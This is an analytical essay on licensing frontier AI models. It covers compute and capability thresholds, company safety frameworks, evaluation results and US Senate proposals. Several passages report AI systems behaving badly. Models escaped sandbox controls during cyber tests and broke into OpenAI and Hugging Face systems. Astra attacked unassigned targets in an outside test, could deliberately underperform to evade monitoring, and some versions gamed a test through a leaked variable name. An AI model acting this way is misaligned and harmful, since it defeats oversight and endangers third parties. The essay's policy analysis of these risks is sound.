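Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 appears to have broken that pattern. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for the newer and more capable model. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's discovery that it could gain more, and faster, by expanding post-training than by expanding pretraining, the initial run. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

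A law that licenses AI systems by training compute must specify which training counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. Training after that usually added about 1% to the total, and the largest share they knew of for a big model was 14%. They also didn't want companies to have to recalculate compute, and perhaps repeat their tests, for every adapted version of a model. But they noted that improvements made after pretraining could already raise a model's capabilities by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

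The 1% figure no longer describes every frontier model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for each, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would put the model above the American threshold, but pretraining alone would leave it well below. The EU's AI Act and *Certified Safe* both count later training by the developer.

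If all training compute counts, regulators must decide how to treat a second company that continues the training. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Anderljung and colleagues worried that someone could download a model below the threshold and train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models with as little as a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. With a threshold of 10²⁶, these requirements could apply to open models from 10²⁴ upward, including DeepSeek-V3.

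Developers can also distill a model, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities with much less compute. The EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate such answers, but its explanatory text doesn't mention the compute that went into training the large model.

Training compute thresholds don't count the compute used to run a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to improve a model's output without further training, such as having it reason step by step or generating many answers and keeping the best. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used the second method, with a reward model choosing among the answers. A regulator can account for such methods when testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but a model below the training threshold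 would not be tested.

### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan responded in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) by suggesting that the law cover companies instead of individual models. They would apply frontier rules to the largest developers, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. Many dangers depend on how a company behaves across all its models, including how it guards its weights and research secrets and uses unreleased models internally. They didn't propose a license, but lawmakers could use the same criterion to decide which companies need one.

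If licensing depended on a developer's spending instead of each model's training compute, OpenAI would be covered even if a model such as GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor. The regulator also wouldn't need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

A threshold based on spending can also cover systems that don't need a license and miss dangerous ones. A carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software that poses no threat beyond the road, while a small company could cheaply distill a dangerous model. Lawmakers can reduce unnecessary coverage by combining criteria. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies its fullest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. But requiring both conditions means the law misses more dangerous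 systems, because a well-funded startup with little revenue avoids the stricter duties.

A company license would also be harder to withdraw than a model license. If a regulator refuses to license one model, customers can keep using the previous version. If it revokes a company's license, every business that relies on that company's models could lose access to them, so the regulator might hesitate even after a serious violation.

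### Objections to licensing at any threshold

Other critics think a better threshold wouldn't help. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023 with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, which nobody can make incapable of harm. He argued that no developer could honestly prove to regulators that a raw model was safe, so access to the full models would end up with a few companies and governments. Everyone else would get only the products those organizations chose to offer. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and to keep its development open.

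Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a government could enforce such a license. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argued that training gets cheaper every year, so a government would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to stop unlicensed models. Licensing would also make many products depend on the same few models. An attack that worked on one model could then work on all the products built on it, and a few companies would have great power over what AI systems may say. A license meant to protect people's beliefs could therefore increase the influence of the companies that hold one, the same kind of power Marcus had warned the Senate about.

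Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged the danger of concentration. Besides subsidies for smaller developers, they suggested giving regulators power to act against abuses of market dominance and supporting wide access to low-risk systems. They also proposed waiting periods before officials could work for companies they had regulated, to guard against regulatory capture. They conceded that if millions of people could train dangerous models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defenses. These measures answer part of Howard's objection, but they depend on a strong, independent regulator, and many critics of licensing doubt that there would be one.

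The enforcement objection is weaker for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Frontier training runs are still expensive enough that few organizations can pay for them, so a government can find them. But each capability gets cheaper to reproduce after it first appears, so a license based on compute can delay the spread of a dangerous capability more easily than prevent it. Whether the delay justifies the burden of licensing depends on how people use the time. A year might be enough to repair vulnerable software or to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

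*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) further argues that testing a model can't reveal dangers that depend on how people use its output. When a model is asked to write a persuasive business email, the danger depends on whether the sender intends to attach an invoice or malware, and the model has no information about that. This argument is convincing for fraud and propaganda, where the harmful output looks like ordinary writing. It is less convincing for detailed instructions for making a pathogen, which are dangerous in themselves and which a developer can test for before release.

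## Licensing by dangerous capability

Altman told Senator Ossoff that a capability threshold would be harder to set than a compute threshold, but more accurate. AI companies have since written capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's first thresholds, from September 2023, as "if-then" commitments, meaning that Anthropic would add safeguards if a model reached a threshold. Under a licensing law, the developer would also need the government's permission. Companies have the most experience with thresholds for two capabilities, helping people make biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

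### From a threat to a test score

To set and apply a capability threshold, a company first describes a threat, including who might cause the harm and what stops them now. It then names the ability that would remove that obstacle, builds tasks that require the ability, runs the model on them and compares the score with a level chosen in advance.

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a test of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI uses it because it believes that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would struggle mainly with laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and skills learned by doing. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 56%, while a group of 36 virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI had set the threshold at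 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI uses both scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the level doesn't decide the rating by itself. An internal committee reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

The table paraphrases the main levels. The wording of CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's policy, and the wording of CB-2 comes from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

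| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give a "novice" with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to equipment |
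| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
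| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new chemical or biological weapon |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

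### Precautionary ratings in biology

Companies first applied the lower biological levels without proof that a model had reached them. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That July, as a precaution, OpenAI gave a High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI had warned the month before that a model might soon reach this level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

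More than a year later, OpenAI still described its High rating for Astra in biology as precautionary. The rating rests partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it calculates a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

| What the test covers | OpenAI's level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
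|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge for making biological threats | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeds the level on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct and on two if they don't. OpenAI thinks models may now score too high on two of the tests for those tests to distinguish between them. It also says that studies of people working in laboratories might eventually change its conclusion.

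The evidence for the Critical level is less direct. OpenAI can't ask a model to build a new pathogen, so it uses safer tasks that seem to need similar skills, such as predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. But OpenAI admits these thresholds are difficult to set. It chose three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise both the thresholds and its methods.

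Anthropic has had to make similar judgments. It thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had probably crossed CB-1. In *Claude Fable 5*, its June system card for Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, it concluded that neither model reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave the same rating, CB-1 but not CB-2, to Claude Opus 5 and, in September, to Claude Opus 5.5. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, as having CB-1 capabilities.

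Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before it rated Mythos 5. It says the revision, which took effect on May 26, 2026, made the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the old version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one covers models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers is closer to the old description than to the new one. If CB-2 decided who needed a license, this revision could have determined whether Mythos 5 did, so the public would have a strong interest in who made it and why.

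### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 that directly tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. They assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

With groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and a difference of one person is weak evidence of an effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chance of success. It does make a very large effect unlikely for the models the novices used, but those dated from mid-2025, about when OpenAI gave its first High rating, and later models may help more.

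A model can do well on test questions and still give a novice little help. In a test, an expert has already identified the problem and described the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may ask the wrong question, and also has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

This is harder when a procedure has several steps, because a model that answers questions about one step very well may make little difference to the result, while one that helps moderately with every step could make a large difference. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 8%. If AI raises the chance on one step to 80%, the overall chance rises only to about 10%. If it raises the chance on every step to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 33%.

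The trial suggests that OpenAI's first High rating may have been a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the rating was unreasonable. OpenAI had to decide before anyone had run a trial like this, and missing a real danger could have been much worse.

### Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity

Tests of cyberattack are more realistic, because a model can attack actual software on an isolated computer and anyone can check whether the attack works. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, found vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself, and OpenAI rated it High.

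On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, making it the first model the company had given that rating. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards and reserved its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

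Astra scored 100% on a public test that asks models to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but remembered a different one and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws.

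OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

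Outside tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates how AI systems could be used in cyberattacks, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

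OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Whether Astra qualifies depends on how hardened a target must be and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the higher rating, but a company appealing a license requirement could use Irregular's findings to argue for the lower one.

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran an outside test, placing a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on.

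OpenAI's own test for unauthorized attacks had ranked the two models the other way around. The models faced very hard tasks with tempting security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The two results are compatible because the set-ups differed and a more capable model may complete more of the attacks it starts. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's test would have seen much more reassuring results for Astra.

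Other models soon got the same rating. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on October 27 that OpenAI had released that model to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, at a lower price than the previous Terra. On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that is also rated Critical and is available only to approved customers. The ability that makes this model dangerous is also useful for defense. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), it helped find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla soon began fixing them.

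### Problems with using the threshold in law

The tests come too late for a license to train. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after it had trained a version capable enough to test and had begun using it internally. Forecasts are unreliable because capabilities can change quickly. On one hacking exercise, OpenAI's best reported score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning for each new model as if it might reach High. A law could do the same, but it would then require a license for models that turned out to be less capable.

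Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. A license that applied only at release would not have prevented this, so a law based on dangerous capabilities probably needs security rules for testing as well.

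Developers run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only when it judges that a launch warrants it and when suitable testing is available. Infobae noted that OpenAI had designed and run the tests it reported for GPT-6 Cyber. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have often chosen the stricter rating when in doubt, but this doesn't show what they would do under a licensing law. A High rating now commits a company to safeguards that it largely designs itself. If it also meant a ten-month wait for permission, the company would have a strong reason to rate its model below High.

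A model could also make test results unreliable by behaving differently when it recognizes a test than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of Astra's behavior. OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can hide what it can do.

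Even without any intent to deceive, models pick up clues that test designers miss. One biology test asked models which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one did. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a variable name in the test that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

A cautious regulator could treat every score as a minimum. OpenAI already does this in principle, because better prompts or further training may bring out abilities that its tests missed. A regulator could also count refusals as correct answers, which moved Astra from below the level to above it on one biology test. But every such allowance adds false alarms. In a related criticism, Koessler and colleagues say that companies base their thresholds mostly on whether a capability could cause great harm and neglect how likely that harm is. Such a threshold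 can be too strict if few attackers could get access to the model, or if society has improved its defenses.

Like a fixed compute threshold, a fixed capability threshold covers more models over time. Less than two months after its first Critical model, OpenAI offered ordinary subscribers another Critical model at a lower price than its predecessor. A regulator that expected to license one or two exceptional models would soon be reviewing much of the industry's product line.

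### Outside testing and safety cases

Independent evaluators would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. A law could have a public body choose the tests and run them, or supervise accredited companies that do. The testers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise the tests would measure its tendency to refuse as much as its knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had this kind of access to Astra. The testers would also need computers secure enough to keep the model from attacking anyone outside.

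The companies accept part of this idea. OpenAI now asks governments to make public institutions strong enough to test models before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review, including how to choose reviewers and what access they get. But AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says this review is required only under certain conditions. A licensing law could require it for every model near a threshold and have the findings go to the regulator first.

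Outside testing still requires judgment, though. Astra's best answer on one SecureBio test was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks, yet SecureBio's experts weren't sure it would work in practice. Good tests in biology also take a lot of expert time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, points out how heavily the company relied on tests that people have to run. A public evaluator would need many of the same specialists and enough money to hire them.

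Marcus wanted license applicants to make a safety case, which focuses more on the conditions of a model's release than on its abilities. Going by OpenAI's framework, a safety case might claim that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring stops misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A regulator could license the release if the evidence supported the claims.

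This approach can treat two equally capable models differently. OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-6 Cyber on a set of known flaws in widely used programs. With its defensive filters on, Astra refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. OpenAI rates both models Critical, but the case for releasing Astra widely depends on how reliably its refusals and filters work. The case for releasing GPT-6 Cyber depends on who its customers are, and OpenAI checks their identity and restricts which computers they can connect from. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make either argument.

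The regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch some of what the model doesn't refuse, so a safety case would have to show how well refusals, filters and monitoring work together.

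OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than its rival. The exception has some logic, since one company's caution prevents less harm when attackers can use another company's model. Under a license, the regulator would decide whether to relax the conditions, and it could act against the rival instead.

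Compute could still serve as the first filter, but it would miss some distilled models. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A licensing law could copy this by requiring every developer, however much compute it uses, to run a short list of cheap automated tests and report strong results. The regulator could then order the full tests for the few models that need them.

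## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework and its 2025 successor

On September 8, 2023, less than four months after questioning Altman, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page plan for an AI law. Companies would need a license if they developed either of two kinds of model. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an unofficial copy of the plan, describes these as "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models "used in high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)". The first criterion is based on capability and the second on use.

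Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. He and Hawley took two years to introduce a bill, and it used neither criterion. It would make companies submit models above a compute threshold to government testing, and it left licensing for Congress to consider later.

### What the framework required and what it left open

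An independent oversight body would issue the licenses. Developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which partly answered the fear of regulatory capture Hawley had raised in May.

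These conditions concern how a company operates, so the license is more like a bank's than an aircraft's type certificate. The framework requires developers to test their models but does not set a result the models must achieve, whereas Altman had proposed tests that a model must pass. Read literally, the framework would let a company with an excellent testing program release a model that did badly on its tests, unless the oversight body added its own standard.

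The senators also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, and they didn't mention a power to refuse or withdraw permission. A body that audits companies "seeking licenses" can presumably refuse some of them, but a statute would need to give it that power explicitly, with grounds for refusal and a deadline.

The first criterion depends on the word "sophisticated", which the senators explained only by giving GPT-4 as an example. It could mean as capable as GPT-4, or among the most capable models of its time. In September 2023 the two readings covered nearly the same handful of models. Developers have since published much smaller models that match the original GPT-4 on many tests, so the first reading would now require licenses for a large and growing number of models. The second would no longer cover GPT-4. By naming GPT-4, the senators went further than Altman or Anderljung and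 colleagues, who didn't want to license existing models.

The use-based criterion puts the duty to get a license on the developer, but the customer often decides how the model is used. For example, a police force might identify a suspect with software that a company sells for sorting holiday photos by face. This is a high-risk use, and the developer may not know about it. Lawmakers could require the police force to get the license instead, or let the developer avoid needing one by forbidding such uses in its contracts. The framework doesn't settle this, and it doesn't list the high-risk situations. It also has no exemption for small firms, academic research or models with published weights.

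The framework addresses influence on beliefs only in its section on legal liability, where the senators asked Congress to prohibit election interference, sexual deepfakes and similar harms directly. A model's power to persuade would not trigger the licensing requirement. The same section would let people sue AI companies for violations of privacy and civil rights, and would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't apply to AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in its client alert, *Oversight of AI*, that this could bring a spate of lawsuits.

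Researchers at CSET responded that before the government can license AI developers, it has to define what it means by safety, responsibility and harm. They suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms to which CSET contributes. Such a database would help much more with facial recognition, where police have already arrested people after false matches, than with a general-purpose model whose worst possible harms have never happened.

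### Microsoft's blueprint for models and data centers

Microsoft published a more detailed licensing plan on May 25, nine days after Altman's testimony. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) divides AI into three layers: the applications people use, the models beneath them, and the data centers that run the models. Microsoft wanted regulators to apply mostly existing law to applications. It proposed new licenses for developers of "highly capable" models and for operators of the data centers that run them.

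A developer would notify the government before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have experts inside and outside the company test the model before release. The developer could then deploy the model only in a licensed data center, whose operator would have to meet security standards and know who its customers were, much as a bank does. For AI that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid, the data center would provide a second way to slow or stop the system if the first failed. Microsoft called these controls "safety brakes."

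Licensing data centers gives a regulator a second point of control. A developer could conceal what its model can do, but it would find it harder to run a large model for millions of users without a data center. The same rule would in effect bar developers from publishing the weights of highly capable models, because people who download the weights can run the models anywhere. It would also send business to large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, that can afford to comply.

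Microsoft wanted to license only a small number of very advanced models. It described compute as a workable but imperfect way to identify them, and unlikely to last as algorithms improved. Defining the dangerous capabilities themselves would last longer but be much more complicated. Microsoft therefore suggested starting with a compute threshold, for which it gave no number, and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order". Altman had ranked the two measures the same way when he answered Senator Ossoff. Companies now apply capability thresholds to themselves, but California's frontier law and the senators' 2025 bill still use compute.

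### The July 2023 hearing

Before they wrote the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing on July 25. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he saw bipartisan agreement forming around several standards, and the first he named was a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development". The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who helped invent modern deep learning; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, all three wanted mandatory rules, but they disagreed about which measures to rely on most.

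Bengio explicitly called for licensing people and organizations, with standard duties to assess and reduce harm and to allow independent audits. He offered four factors for judging a system's danger: who has access to it, whether it acts as its makers intend, its raw intellectual power, and how much it can affect the world, directly or through people. Compute and capability thresholds mainly address intellectual power. A licensing criterion built on all four factors would require facts about the release as well as the model, so a developer couldn't be sure before training whether it would need a license.

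He didn't expect a legislature to get the definition of a dangerous system right. Companies that had just made voluntary safety promises to the White House probably disagreed about it, he said, so the government needed its own definition and would have to keep changing it, which was one of his reasons for wanting an agency. He also estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he didn't explain the calculation to the senators, and it's hard to see what data could support it.

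Russell supported licensing, third-party tests and a national agency, but put more weight on recalls. If a system broke a rule, for example by defaming someone or helping terrorists make a biological weapon, the government would take it off the market until the company could show that the violation would never happen again. Russell doubted that any agency could match the companies' resources. He cited figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into startups trying to build AGI, about ten times what the National Science Foundation spends on all of science. The threat of a recall that could put it out of business would force a company to spend its own money on understanding how its models work.

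A recall rule avoids much of the difficulty of setting licensing criteria, because nobody needs to decide in advance which systems are dangerous. It covers any system that breaks a rule, whatever its size. But a recall may come only after someone has been hurt, and Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers ignore recalls even for ordinary products. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

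Amodei proposed that new and more powerful models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, some of them run by outside experts and government national security specialists. He did not call this requirement a license, but it amounts to one. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should be in charge, and cared more about having restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

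That deadline came from six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could supply some of what textbooks and Google leave out about making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years. Anthropic's view in early 2026 that a model had probably crossed CB-1 fits his forecast, but the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the forecast may have been too early, at least for beginners.

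Amodei was also the most worried about how a licensing agency would know what to approve. He said that without a better science of measurement, licensing would be "a rubber stamp". When Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise but thought being able to change the tests mattered more. He compared regulators to people a few years after the invention of flight, looking at big machines and wondering which would crash.

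Influence on voters came up repeatedly. Russell described giving a model everything a person had written online and having it produce disinformation tailored to that person, then doing the same "for a million people before lunch". (Later experiments found that such tailoring adds little persuasive effect.) The witnesses suggested labels on AI-generated material, watermarks, and limiting social media accounts to people who had proved their identity, but nobody proposed licensing persuasive models. Russell warned more than once against creating a "Ministry of Truth".

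Bengio and Amodei both objected to some open releases of AI models. Although he had long advocated open source, Bengio wanted the government to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, because people can cheaply retrain them as internet trolls or worse. Amodei saw little danger in the open models released so far, and he wanted room for small and medium ones. But he objected to large companies releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models, which they could then no longer monitor. The senators had already written to Meta about this after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked.

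### Smith, Dally and Hartzog on the framework

Blumenthal and Hawley held a third hearing on September 12, four days after they announced the framework. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported both of the framework's criteria. He told the senators to require licenses for advanced models and for uses in high-risk scenarios, with an independent agency to oversee them. His proposal went beyond Microsoft's blueprint, which had left most applications to existing law.

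William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was open only to something like the use-based criterion. He said that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification where necessary, and that less risky ones should face less. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He also argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, so others would build the models if the United States restricted its own developers. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose limits on training, but Dally's point about foreign developers holds for any national license, and the framework addressed it only through export controls.

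Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought many popular proposals were too weak. He described transparency, audits, bias reduction and ethical principles as half measures, and wanted lawmakers to add duties of loyalty to users, rules on how companies design their systems, and bans on some systems. His criticism applies to the framework's license, because its four conditions are mostly programs that a competent company can set up. Hartzog has long argued for banning facial recognition. A company could meet the conditions with a facial recognition system that never misidentifies anyone, and its accuracy would make it better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. A license can make such a system more reliable, but a legislature that objects to the surveillance itself would have to ban the system.

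### Objections from companies and open-source developers

Google had argued against a central AI regulator in June 2023, in comments to the Commerce Department. It preferred what it called a hub-and-spoke approach, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the agencies that already oversee banking, medicine and other industries. Google reasoned that those agencies understand the settings in which people use AI, while a "Department of AI" would write general rules that fit none of those settings well.

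This is a reasonable alternative for the second half of the senators' framework. A banking regulator probably knows better than a new AI agency how a lending model can go wrong. The alternative is less persuasive for models like GPT-4. If a chatbot helps someone plan a cyberattack or grow a pathogen, neither the banking regulator nor the FDA is clearly responsible, and each could reasonably assume that another agency is handling it.

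Meta had the most to lose from strict licensing because it published the weights of its leading models. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and accused companies that supported such regulation of seeking regulatory capture under the guise of safety. Later that month, he joined dozens of researchers and executives in signing a statement organized by Mozilla. They accepted that open models can be misused, but argued that so can closed ones, and that letting more people examine a model makes it safer.

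The framework's incident-reporting condition gave open developers reason to object, because a company that has published a model's weights usually learns of misuse only if somebody tells it. An oversight body could accept a weaker reporting program from open developers, but it would then have the least information about the models that are hardest to control. If it instead held every developer to the same standard, it would make publishing weights nearly impossible.

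Trade groups mostly argued for a lighter requirement than a license. On the same day that Smith endorsed licenses, Victoria Espinel, who heads the software industry association BSA, told a different Senate subcommittee that Congress should require companies to conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Her proposal accepts the use-based criterion but replaces the license with these assessments. BSA's members disagreed about licensing. Microsoft wanted it, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress that week not to create a licensing regime.

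### The Stanford-led feasibility analysis

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a Stanford-led group including Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence examined licensing more systematically. They compared it with disclosure, registration and auditing, and considered whether each could work technically and whether the government had the institutions to run it. They also looked for two kinds of misalignment, in which a rule doesn't match the harm it is supposed to prevent or its goals conflict with one another.

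Licensing is technically feasible only if the agency has standards it can apply. Most people agree that AI should be safe, fair and trustworthy, but computer scientists don't agree on how to measure these qualities, and Guha and colleagues saw no clear path to agreement. The framework's four conditions only postpone this problem. An auditor can confirm that a company has a risk-management program, but can't judge whether the program is any good without knowing which risks matter.

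The institutional difficulties include deciding who in the government should be in charge, finding the expertise, and keeping the rules from growing in scope. Licensing can also keep out smaller competitors, as Marcus had warned the Senate. Guha and colleagues wanted lawmakers to specify a rule's purpose before choosing the rule, and to consider whether a law unrelated to AI might fix the problem better.

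Facial recognition shows how the framework's goals can conflict. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups, a company needs test photographs labeled by ethnicity. A strict data-governance program, which the framework also requires, might keep the company from collecting them. An agency can choose a compromise, but the framework doesn't rank the goals.

Some of this criticism is weaker now than it was in 2023, when the detailed tests that companies and governments now run for biological and cyber capabilities barely existed. A licensing agency could use these tests, although they still leave much to judgment. The criticism remains about as strong for fairness and trustworthiness.

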